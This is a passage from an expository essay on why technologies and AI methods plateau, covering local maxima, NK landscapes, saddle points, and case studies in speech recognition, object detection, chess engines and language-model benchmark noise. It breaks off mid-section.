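Studies from 2026 suggest the ceiling is harder to find early than it had seemed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that nobody can estimate it reliably until a run levels off. Most of their runs were too short for that, so they fitted a logarithmic curve instead.

Early training results can give a forecaster little reason to expect one model to keep improving and another to level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Over the first 200 training steps, a logistic curve, which levels off, and a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising, fitted the results almost equally well. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling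 the computing power used, the copy trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the logarithmic curve and kept improving, while the copy trained on both levelled off.

They also suggest why reinforcement learning levels off. In their theory, the training mostly makes a model choose more often among strategies it already has. This can't raise the score further once the model always chooses a strategy that works. After that, the score depends on how well the model carries the strategy out. Their comparison of answers before and after training gives this some support. The model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. But about 13% of the later answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies may have been new, or too rare to turn up in 16 tries.

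Making more attempts per problem during training does not remove the limit. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts rises with available computing power and then levels off. On hard problems, 512 attempts per problem gave worse final results than fewer attempts did.

Part of the levelling-off may come from using a score that can't exceed 100%. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* instead uses a version of Elo, the rating system for chess players, which has no maximum. The rating rises logarithmically with computing power, and the fitted line predicts results at up to 100 times the computing power. But the 100% limit can't explain why the 8-billion-parameter model stopped near 65%.

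### Ceilings and rising costs

Dependence between parts makes improvement harder but never impossible. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a technology's cost keeps falling towards zero. The chip industry likewise kept doubling density, but it had to employ more researchers to do so. The effort required can still stop a team as effectively as a hard limit would. In the model, if each change affects ten parts and the team has already made a million attempts, it needs about a billion to halve its costs again.

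Random search has a ceiling only if some possible design is better than all the others. Muth's fixed set of techniques guarantees that a best design exists, but a team with a large enough set may run out of money long before it gets close to that design. Pretraining has a different kind of limit, because no amount of computing power makes it possible to predict text perfectly. For example, someone who has written "I really like" may go on to write either "chocolate" or "tea".

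The clearest evidence of a true ceiling comes from reinforcement learning, but that ceiling is specific to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe, all of which AI companies change. Shen and colleagues trained models of various sizes to solve chess puzzles and found that the loss after pretraining predicted a model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

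A company whose reinforcement learning has levelled off can therefore go back and pretrain a better model. In the chess experiments, the best split of the budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed as the budget grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%, because further pretraining had begun to yield less. As long as a company can improve both stages, a ceiling in one makes further progress more expensive but doesn't stop it.

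## Local maxima and the new approaches that got past them

In the random-search models above, a team that keeps trying will eventually find something better. Real teams can run out of improvements because they only try certain kinds of change. A design that beats everything they can reach with those changes is a local maximum, but it may stop being one if the team tries larger changes.

Suppose the owner of a small café is deciding whether to offer a longer menu, whether to hire a second cook and whether to rent a bigger kitchen. Three digits show her choices in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table gives her monthly profit in thousands of dollars.

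| Menu, cook, kitchen | Profit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 5 | The small café runs well |
| 100 | 4 | One cook can't keep up with the longer menu |
| 010 | 4 | Two cooks get in each other's way |
| 001 | 4 | She pays rent for space nobody uses |
| 110 | 3 | Two cooks struggle with a long menu in a tiny kitchen |
| 101 | 3 | She pays more rent, and the only cook is overworked |
| 011 | 6 | Two cooks serve more customers from the short menu |
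| 111 | 9 | Two cooks have room for a menu that draws a crowd |

Her profit starts at $5,000. If she makes one change at a time and reverses whatever loses money, she will try all three changes, reverse them all and still make $5,000. But if she hires the cook and rents the kitchen in the same month, her profit rises to $6,000, and a longer menu then raises it to $9,000. Her starting point is therefore a local maximum only if she is limited to one change at a time.

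She could also keep making single changes and accept a bad month. Renting the kitchen would cut her profit to $4,000, and hiring the cook would then raise it to $6,000. But she can't tell in advance which loss to accept. The longer menu would also cut her profit by $1,000, and either of the other changes would then cut it by another $1,000.

Trying larger changes takes a long time when there are many decisions. A design with 100 yes/no choices has 100 possible single changes, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At one test a day, a team could try all 100 single changes in just over three months, but trying every pair would take more than 13 years, so the team has to guess which pairs are worth trying.

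### Rugged landscapes

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the *NK model*, which shows how such traps arise. N is the number of parts in a design, and K is the number of other parts that affect how well each part works. Suppose each part has two possible settings. For each part, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every combination of that part's setting and the settings of the K parts that affect it. A design's score is the average of these numbers over its N parts.

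If K is 0, the team can choose the better setting for each part separately, and there is only one peak. If K is N − 1, changing any part changes every number in the average, so the new score is unrelated to the old one. A design is then a local maximum if it happens to be the best of N + 1 unrelated designs, namely itself and the N designs that differ from it in one part. The chance of that is 1/(N + 1). Since there are 2^N designs in all, the average number of local maxima is

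2^N / (N + 1)

For three parts this gives two, which is also how many the café has (000 and 111). For 20 parts it gives about 50,000.

Most of these peaks are low. With 100 parts and K = 99, a random design scores 0.50 on average, a typical local maximum about 0.57 and the best design about 0.81. With K = 0, the best design scores only about 0.67, but a team that makes one change at a time will always reach it. Kauffman called this kind of harm from too many connections a "complexity catastrophe". *Avoiding Complexity Catastrophe in Coevolutionary Pockets* examines whether it can also affect firms.

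The team in McNerney and colleagues' model never gets stuck at a local maximum, because it draws new versions of all the affected parts at once, and these always have a chance of being better. In the NK model, by contrast, each part has a fixed list of settings. Engineering resembles both models, because engineers usually work with existing parts but sometimes invent new ones.

In 1997 Levinthal applied the NK model to organisations in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*. His simulated organisations improved through small changes, and the peak each one found depended on where it started, so an organisation's form at its founding shaped it long afterwards. When the environment changed, organisations with tightly connected parts often failed, and those that survived had usually reorganised successfully. Loosely connected ones could survive by making small adjustments. Marengo, Settepanella and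 Valente (2023) make the general point that local adaptation leads to the closest peak, which may be very far from the best.

### Other causes of a plateau

A team on a plateau, like the typist, may be stuck for reasons other than a local maximum. Each cause would look different if the team investigated further:

| Cause of the plateau | What the team would find |
|---|---|
| Local maximum | Every small change lowers the score, but a very different design scores higher |
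| Ceiling of the approach | Even very different designs within the approach stay below a level that a person or another approach can pass |
| Too little effort | The score rises again when the same approach gets more people, data or computing power |
| Saturated test | The score stays near the best attainable, while the same systems keep improving on a harder test |

A team can check fairly directly whether more effort helps, whether it still makes progress on a harder test, and, if it can try them all, whether small changes help. But it can't confirm that it is at a local maximum until someone finds a better design, and by then the knowledge is much less useful. Establishing a ceiling is even harder, because the team would have to rule out designs within the approach that nobody has thought of.

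A plateau can have more than one cause. The café is at a local maximum, but the owner may also lack the money to hire a cook and rent a kitchen in the same month. More money would then help her, but only if she spent it on both changes at once.

### Spaces with very many dimensions

Some researchers doubt that bad local maxima are common in machine learning. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, which can number in the billions, to reduce its error. So the equivalent of a local maximum is a *local minimum*, where every small change to the weights raises the error. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that training rarely gets stuck in a bad local minimum.

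A point where the error's slope is zero in every direction is a local minimum only if the error curves upward in all of them. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point in three dimensions would be a local minimum one time in eight. In 100 dimensions the chance would be about one in 10^30. The directions are not independent, but results from statistical physics lead to a similar conclusion for random smooth surfaces. Nearly all flat points with a high error on these surfaces are *saddle points*, where some directions lead up and others down. The few local minima tend to have errors close to the lowest possible.

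Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to classify shrunken pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects. They located flat points and measured the share of directions that curved downward at each. Points with higher error had a larger share, as the theory predicts. They also found many directions with almost no curvature, which explains how training can look stuck at a saddle point when the way down is so gentle at first that progress nearly stops.

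The surface 5x² − y² shows why the method of training matters. It has a saddle point at x = 0, y = 0, and the way down is along y. Suppose training starts at x = 1, y = 0.1:

- *Gradient descent*, which moves downhill in proportion to the slope, increases y by only 20% per step if the step size is 0.1.
- *Newton's method*, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, jumps straight to the saddle point and stops there. The curvature along y is negative, so the division reverses the direction of the step.
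- The method that Dauphin and colleagues proposed divides by the size of the curvature and ignores its sign. It doubles y with every step and so escapes quickly.

This is a good reason not to assume that a neural network has stopped learning because it is in a local minimum, but a much weaker reason to think that engineering teams don't get stuck. A computer training a network calculates the slope for all the weights at once and can take millions of tiny steps. A team choosing between hand-written rules and a neural network can't go one per cent of the way and measure whether that helped. It may have to spend months building the new system before it gets a score.

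High dimensions don't keep the team from getting stuck at a poor design either, if its choices interact strongly enough. In the NK model with 100 parts and K = 99, only one design in 101 is a local maximum. But a team that keeps only improvements will end up at one of them, and most are far worse than the best design. The smooth surfaces have better minima because nearby points have similar errors, so one can learn something from a small step about what lies further on. How much a team can learn about large engineering changes from small ones surely varies from one problem to another.

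A team's plateau may also be like a saddle point, where a small change would help but nobody has tried it. The more precise arithmetic that raised the apparent ceiling for Khatri and colleagues was such a change.

### Speech recognition

Researchers in speech recognition used the idea of a local optimum to criticise their own field. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, wrote that years of tuning had led to "a local minimum in the space of all possible techniques". Bourlard argued that almost any sufficiently new approach would therefore make more mistakes at first, and that a field that accepted only lower error rates would suppress innovation. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a longer paper under the same title.

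One approach that Bourlard cites as an eventual success first raised the error rate to 130%. The rate can exceed 100% because the *word error rate* counts wrong, missing and extra words, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. If someone says ten words and the system gets all ten wrong and adds three more, the rate is 130%.

Speech recognition had plenty of room to improve. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, compared machines with people on six collections of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors, even on speech read aloud in a quiet room.

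Most speech recognisers combined two statistical tools. A *hidden Markov model* represented speech as a sequence of states, each roughly a piece of a sound, and a *Gaussian mixture model* used a sum of bell curves to judge how well each moment of the recording fitted each state. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* that with enough bell curves, the mixture model can represent any pattern to any accuracy, so the approach had no strict ceiling. But it can need a huge number of them for a pattern that another kind of model captures simply, such as points close to the surface of a sphere. They suspected that speech is such a pattern, because a speaker produces it by varying a fairly small number of things.

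Researchers had tried neural networks around 1990, with some success. But the computers and training methods of the time couldn't handle networks with many layers and large amounts of data, and the gains from small networks were too modest to displace the bell curves. Some researchers kept working on neural networks. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues described a system for transcribing news broadcasts that used a neural network alongside a hidden Markov model.

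By 2012 four research groups had used networks with many layers to beat highly tuned versions of the old system, sometimes by a large margin. On Switchboard, a standard test using telephone calls, one such network cut errors by a third after training on 309 hours of speech. A later system that combined several kinds of network reduced the error rate to 8.0%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported reaching 5.8%, again by combining many networks.

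Bourlard was right that a very different technique would do much better, but it is less clear that the field had to accept higher error rates to get there. According to Hinton and colleagues, the early neural networks mainly lacked faster computers and better training methods. On that account, switching to neural networks would bring a large improvement only once both were available.

The new networks also replaced only the recogniser's bell curves and left the hidden Markov model in place. Researchers used the old system to label which state each moment of the training recordings belonged to, then trained the networks on those labels. They could therefore replace the old approach one part at a time.

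By the time the machine error rate on Switchboard reached 5.8%, there was little room left for improvement. Xiong and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.9% for professional transcribers on the same calls, in which strangers discuss a set topic. On CallHome, a test made of calls between friends and family, they found 11.0% for the machine and 11.3% for the professionals. Researchers at IBM had people transcribe the calls again and concluded, in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), that machines could match people on Switchboard but hadn't yet, and that matching them on CallHome was "a distant dream". One reason was that the training data consisted almost entirely of calls like those in Switchboard. A plateau on Switchboard after 2017 would have been a sign that the test was nearly exhausted, while speech recognition still had much room to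 improve on calls between friends and family.

### Object detection

The evidence of a plateau is clearer in object detection, where a program draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. The standard test, PASCAL VOC, has 20 kinds of object. The score, *mean average precision*, is high if the program finds most objects of each kind and makes few false detections.

Most systems described each part of an image with hand-designed summaries of the directions of its edges. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) that progress had been slow from 2010 to 2012. Researchers were getting small gains by combining several systems or slightly changing successful ones, as one would expect near a local maximum. On the 2010 version of the test, a popular older method scored 33.4%, and the best system,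 which also used information about the rest of the scene, scored 40.4%.

Their own system, R-CNN, scored 53.7%. It works in four steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A neural network turns the square into 4,096 numbers.
4. A simple classifier for each kind of object uses those numbers to decide whether the region contains one.

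Only the third step used a new kind of method. Another team had used the same region proposals with hand-designed features and scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% before a final correction to the position of its boxes. Most of the gain probably came from the network's features, although the two systems also used different classifiers.

R-CNN's success also depended on how the network was trained and used. PASCAL has too few labelled pictures to train a large network, so Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on a much larger collection in which each picture has a label but no boxes. They then trained it further on PASCAL, which added another 8 points. At about the same time, a different team had a neural network predict the positions of the boxes directly. That network scored 30.5% on the 2007 version of the test, where R-CNN scored 58.5%. So someone who tried neural networks with the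 wrong combination of other choices could easily have concluded that they were no good for detection.

This kind of network was also an old one, which researchers had used heavily in the 1990s and then mostly abandoned for other methods. They returned to it after 2012, when one trained on 1.2 million labelled images did far better than its rivals at naming what a picture shows. As in speech, part of what ended the plateau came from outside the field's own test, in this case a large dataset and a result on a neighbouring problem.

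Once R-CNN worked, hill climbing was useful again. A training region counted as background if its overlap with a real object fell below a threshold, and the team tried six values for that threshold. The best was 0.3. Raising it to 0.5 reduced the score by 5 points, and setting it to 0 reduced the score by 4.

### Chess engines

A chess program needs a way to search through possible moves and a way to judge the positions it reaches. For years, the developers of Stockfish, a leading free program, wrote the code for judging positions by hand. Experts turned chess concepts into formulas, and the project tested changes to the formulas by playing thousands of games between versions, which is an almost pure form of hill climbing.

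In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the chess engine to take over judging positions, but kept the existing search. They trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a test in which the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264 against the version without it. This was 63% of the points, or an advantage of about 93 Elo points.

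Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined positions at only half the speed of the old one. A team that measured progress by speed would have rejected the neural network. Stockfish's developers judged changes by the results of games, so the network looked better from the first official tests. Programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had introduced the idea earlier and may have done much of the work needed to develop it.

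The improved program became Stockfish 12, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports an estimated gain of 130 points over version 11. The program's overall strength had not plateaued before this. The developers' announcement of Stockfish 14 put the average gain over the previous five years at about 80 points a year, so the network added roughly a year and a half of normal progress at once. The hand-written evaluation of positions may still have been close to a local maximum, with the earlier gains coming from better search. If so, nobody could have noticed it from the program's rating alone.

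At first, the developers kept the old formulas for positions that were almost decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. They also hoped to feed the formulas into the network or the search, but that didn't work out. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports that the formulas made up about a quarter of the program's code and added only about 2 Elo points by the time the developers deleted them. The developers still thought these were probably the best hand-written formulas of their kind. Stockfish 16.1, the first version without them, was up to 27 Elo points stronger than the previous version.

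### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks cases like these have a common cause. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Later the program plateaus, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computing power for search or learning.

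His explanation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper, while researchers work as if it were fixed. During a single project they may be right to do so, because the computers hardly change and expert knowledge is one of the few ways to do better. Soon afterwards, much more computing power is available, but they have made their program too complicated to use it well. In the café example, the rent on the bigger kitchen would fall every year while the owner perfected her short menu, so the best combination would change even if she did nothing.

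Sutton's examples begin earlier than the three cases above. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models were themselves the new approach in the 1970s, when they beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep networks later outperformed part of that approach.

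According to Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* article, a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference found "strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This gives them some support, though researchers may also adopt a method because it is fashionable. A second study tested the principles more directly in reinforcement learning, where general methods for stabilising training did much better than improvements designed specifically for that field.

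The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in a post titled *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), granting that Sutton had many good examples. But the best objection to Sutton's advice comes from those same examples, because the winning programs have a great deal of human knowledge built into them. Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in the picture. This builds in the human insight that a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. R-CNN relied on a separate program to propose regions. The designers of Stockfish's network made it fast by using the fact that a typical chess move changes only a small part of the calculation.

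People still have to decide what to build into a program, and the successful choices seem to be those that let it make better use of computing power and data. Sutton's account of AI's history still mostly holds, but his advice becomes harder to follow, because a researcher can't tell which knowledge will help just by asking whether it came from a human.

Sutton's pattern is also much easier to see afterwards. Neural networks were already a general learning method around 1990, but a speech researcher who bet on them then had to wait about two decades for them to succeed. A forecaster needs to know how long the next wait will be, and the pattern gives no way to calculate that. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the lesson extends. Search and learning have worked on a range of problems, but nobody has clearly established where that range ends or what to do beyond it if today's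 methods run into diminishing returns.

### Whether another S-curve always follows

People often describe these histories as *successive S-curves*, in which each approach levels off and a better one overtakes it. But speech, vision and chess are poor evidence that a plateau is always just a delay, because they are well known partly for the breakthroughs that ended their plateaus. Tesla's changes of architecture and the jump in performance when language models learned to reason step by step have the same problem. A fair test would start with a list of technologies and follow all of them, whether or not anything replaced them.

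Sood and Tellis (2004), in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution*, examined 23 technologies and asked whether the S-curve is a law or a self-fulfilling prophecy. Managers who expect a technology to level off may stop investing in it, which makes it level off. Their results in a 2005 article on 14 technologies contradicted the idea of a single S-curve. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, and rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once, or not at all.

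*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) later turned this pattern into a forecasting method. Its "Step And Wait" model estimates the time between improvements in each technology and the size of each improvement. The study compared this model with several others on 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, screens and computer memory. Each model predicted the last five years of data from the earlier years.

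In the basic versions of the models, the typical error was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 for a logistic (S-shaped) curve and 0.45 for an exponential curve. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.24, slightly lower than the logistic curve's. When the models also used information such as the number of competing technologies, Step And Wait had the lowest error for 10 of the 25 technologies, and the logistic curve for five.

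The waits varied enormously. The table shows the model's averages for four kinds of lamp, where performance means light per unit of power:

| Lamp | Introduced | Wait between improvements | Gain from each improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent | 1879 | 19.7 years | 12% |
| Arc discharge | 1908 | 10.1 years | 11% |
| Gas discharge | 1932 | 14.0 years | 31% |
| LED | 1965 | 3.6 years | 40% |

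The incandescent lamp is the clearest example of a lasting plateau. It improved by about an eighth every 20 years, and no later burst of improvement made it competitive with LEDs in efficiency. By contrast, magnetic computer memory went an average of only 1.25 years before improving again. Knowing only that a technology is on a plateau is therefore little help in forecasting when it will next improve.

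A plateau can also end without a new approach. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then took the lead again after almost 20 years. Older computer screens also recovered, but only briefly. LCDs first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, the tubes regained the lead for a few years, and LCDs passed them for good in 2001. A manager who treated the first crossing as final would have been wrong for several years, but Sony made a longer-lasting mistake by continuing to invest in tubes.

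These results need careful interpretation because Sood and colleagues measured only the best product on sale each year. A company might have been improving its technology steadily in the laboratory before releasing anything. The researchers also had no figures for research spending, so some of the flat periods may reflect a lack of effort, and those wouldn't count as plateaus by the definition used here. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020) go further in *Choosing Technology*, arguing that the S-curve results partly from firms' strategic choices and is not a fixed property of the technology.

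The study gives mixed evidence on whether a crowded field shortens the wait. More recent technologies had shorter waits and larger improvements. But for a given date of introduction, technologies with more competitors had longer waits and smaller improvements. Sood and colleagues attribute this to having to share money and researchers. They counted rival technologies rather than teams. Extra teams may add little to the chance of leaving a local maximum if they all tune the same design. Starting from different designs may lead them to different peaks, one of which could be much higher.

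## Why teams mistake a local maximum for a solution

A team at a local maximum should look for a different design, but it has no reason to while it believes its current one will reach the goal. Musk admitted that his team had believed this several times. A team can believe this because it assumes recent progress will continue, as the typist would if she expected to gain another 15 words a minute every month. It can also mistake a partial success that leads elsewhere for a step towards the goal.

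A partial success can mislead a team even if progress never slows. Suppose a translation program replaces each word with an entry from its dictionary, and its developers add a thousand entries a month. Its vocabulary will grow steadily for years. But adding entries will not enable the program to determine whether "bank" in a particular sentence means the edge of a river or a business that lends money. The developers could forecast the size of the dictionary perfectly and still be wrong about when the program will translate well.

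### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher, called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*. In his account, quoted in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), researchers solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close. They did not realise that these were the easiest problems and that the few remaining ones were very hard. Five government agencies spent about $20 million on the work over ten years. In 1966 a government report found neither useful machine translation nor any prospect of it.

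Dreyfus, a philosopher, saw the same pattern in programs that played games, solved puzzles and recognised letters. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes his later description of the fallacy as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress".

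A team can mistake a local maximum for a solution because its measurements correctly show progress, just as someone who climbs a tree to reach the moon does get closer to it. To get any further, the team may have to abandon its method, accept worse results at first, and develop a different method that uses little of what it has learned.

Dreyfus considered two explanations for the slowdown he saw. Progress might be like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each further gain costs more energy, or it might require "entirely different techniques". The first possibility resembles a power law, and the second a local maximum. He thought AI needed different techniques. Later history makes it possible to check some of his cases:

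| Early success | Later success | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program that played like a weak amateur | A program beat the world champion in 1997 | Far more search |
| Word-by-word translation | Translation between hundreds of languages | Neural networks that learn from examples |
| Recognising printed letters from hand-chosen features | Recognising objects in photographs | Neural networks that learn their own features |
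| The perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958 | Deep neural networks | More data, faster chips and better training |

Chess is the strongest counterexample to Dreyfus's argument. He wrote that the leading program, MacHack, seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as he expected given the limits of digital computers. MacHack once spent fifteen minutes considering 26,000 possibilities, while a human player considers 100 or 200. He concluded that people must be doing something other than counting through moves. He was probably right about people, but a machine didn't have to play the way they do to win, and one using massive search eventually beat Kasparov.

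Dreyfus's argument fits translation better, because today's translation programs do not descend from the mechanical dictionary in any useful sense. In pattern recognition, two researchers he quotes complained that no program could generate its own features. Dreyfus thought even this was too optimistic, because one program could already partly do so and the larger problem remained. Decades later, R-CNN ended a plateau in object detection mostly by replacing hand-designed features with learned ones, so the two researchers had identified an important missing capability long before anyone could build it.

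The perceptron was a first step, and Mitchell calls it a rudimentary precursor of deep networks. But anyone who expected in 1958 that the remaining steps would follow soon was wrong by half a century. That year, the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see, reproduce itself and be conscious. In 1969, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem.

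Teams can check for a local maximum by naming something the goal requires and asking how their present method could ever provide it. Bar-Hillel's colleagues could have asked how their method would choose a word's meaning from its context. But the check fails if the critic names something that turns out to be unnecessary, as Dreyfus did with chess.

Work on a different problem can also supply the missing piece. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, gives a version of the argument in which someone climbs Mount Everest as a start on a trip to the moon. It then warns of the opposite mistake of working ineffectually on the real problem when neighbouring problems would reveal its key parts. R-CNN, for example, benefited from work on a neighbouring problem because it depended on a network that had first learned to label whole pictures.

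Whether a system counts as a first step also depends on the goal. Chess programs were a first step towards better chess, but Mitchell notes that people hailed the program that beat Kasparov as the first step of an AI revolution. People also described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. That claim looks more plausible now than it did in 2021, since later language models can do much more, including prove new theorems. But we still don't know how many different approaches general AI will need.

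### The competency trap

Sometimes a team finds a better method but rejects it because they are not yet good at using it. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call this a *competency trap*. An organisation gets good results from an inferior method, so it uses that method more and gets better at it. It never practises the superior method enough to make switching worthwhile.

Suppose clerks in an office process invoices. A fully skilled clerk could process 60 an hour with the old software or 90 with the new. The clerks have reached 95% of full skill with the old software, so they each process 57 an hour. With the new software they start at 40%, or 36 an hour, and each week of practice closes a fifth of the remaining gap to full skill.

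| Week | Old software: invoices an hour | New software: invoices an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 36 |
| 2 | 57 | 47 |
| 3 | 57 | 55 |
| 4 | 57 | 62 |
| 5 | 57 | 68 |
| 6 | 57 | 72 |
| 7 | 57 | 76 |

In a three-week trial, the new software does worse than the old software every week. If the office keeps using it, the new software does better from the fourth week and makes up for the lost work during the seventh. A new office whose clerks had 40% skill with both programs would process 24 invoices an hour with the old one and 36 with the new one, so it would choose correctly on the first day.

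The trap is weaker when the new method is much better than the old one. If the new software allowed 150 invoices an hour, clerks new to it would process 60 and the office would switch at once. Levitt and March add that the danger falls when people quickly get better at using a new method, but rises when they are quick to decide which method they prefer. An office that decides after one week is more likely to get stuck than one that waits two months.

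Speech researchers around 1990 faced something like this with neural networks, though practice alone would not have been enough without faster computers.

A team may also misread the evidence once its method starts to fail. According to Levitt and March, people who favour a policy tend to take its failures as a sign that nobody has pursued it vigorously enough. A team that thinks this way at a local maximum will respond to a plateau by putting more effort into the same design. Sometimes, though, a method does only need more effort. Someone who insisted in 1972 that chess programs only needed more search would have been right.

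### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes *exploitation*, which means refining what already works, from *exploration*, which means trying new possibilities. The rewards of exploration are less certain, take longer to arrive and often go to another part of the organisation. So an organisation that repeats whatever has worked will gradually shift towards exploitation, even if nobody decides to stop exploring.

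March also built a simulation in which an organisation's members can all come to agree on the same mistakes. Reality consists of 30 facts, each of them true or false. Fifty people start with random opinions about these facts, including no opinion on some of them. The organisation also has an official view, which starts out blank. Two things happen in each round:

1. Wherever a person disagrees with the official view, that person adopts it with probability p₁.
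2. The official view learns from the people who are right about more facts than it is. If k more of these people disagree with it on some fact than agree, it changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k.

For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and the disagreeing side leads by three people, the official view changes 87.5% of the time.

In March's simulation, everyone eventually agrees with the official view about everything, and nothing changes after that, even though some of the shared beliefs may be false. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting and found that organisations whose members adopted the official view slowly ended up knowing more. They did best by far when the official view was also updated quickly from members' beliefs. Slow adoption helps because the official view can be improved only by drawing on people who disagree with it, and quick learners stop disagreeing too soon.

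A mixture of fast and slow learners also ended up knowing more than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average speed. Before everyone agreed, the fast learners benefited from the slow ones, but not vice versa. Each person therefore had a reason to learn quickly, even though the organisation needed some slow learners.

The people in this model never observe reality directly, but AI researchers can test their programs. Testing should let them correct a false belief even if everyone on the team shares it, provided they compare the program with strong rivals and the test is precise enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck.

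### Improvements that did not add up

For a decade, these comparisons often failed in research on document retrieval, the technology behind search engines. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected results from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. The papers tested programs on shared collections of documents and queries from an evaluation called TREC. They usually reported mean average precision, which in this field is high when a program lists the relevant documents near the top.

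Many papers reported significant improvements, but scores on the standard search tasks did not rise over the decade. Only three papers had any results that beat the best automatic system from the original TREC evaluations. Terrier, a free search program, scored 0.248 on one of these tasks, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

The individual improvements could all have been real. Suppose the best existing program scores 0.30. One team builds a simple program that scores 0.20, adds an idea and reaches 0.23. The next year another team also starts at 0.20, adds a different idea and reaches 0.24. Both teams can report a large gain, but neither has improved on the best program. Adding their ideas to that program might not help, because it may already avoid the errors those ideas correct. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues,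 2009) found that the starting programs were often worse than the median entry in the original evaluation.

The problem was also hard to notice from any single paper, because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections, many made by splitting or combining the standard ones. Armstrong and colleagues considered whether the best original entry was an unfair standard because it might have won partly by luck. But later researchers had up to a decade of hindsight that the original entrants lacked. The survey could also detect progress, since scores on one web search task kept improving.

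The doubts continued when researchers first turned to neural networks. *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019) recounts Jimmy Lin's complaint that the neural networks in two recent papers beat weak rivals but did no better than a well-tuned older method based on matching words. Lin took back his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing a single year's progress. Google had released BERT, a neural network first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and programs based on it brought large, real gains in retrieval.

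### A re-test of language models

Language-model researchers have faced similar problems, and the same model can also get very different scores on the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested methods reported to make small models better at mathematics, many of which used reinforcement learning. One popular test, the 2024 AIME, has 30 competition problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

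A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three tests, changing only the *seed*, the number that determines these random choices. The standard deviation of the scores was typically 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on the smallest tests.

Hill climbing can make this noise look like progress. Suppose a team tries ten changes that make no difference, tests each one once and keeps the best. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner should score almost 8 points above the true average. The team will think it has made a breakthrough, and its next ten changes will have to beat a score inflated by luck.

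Other details also changed the scores:

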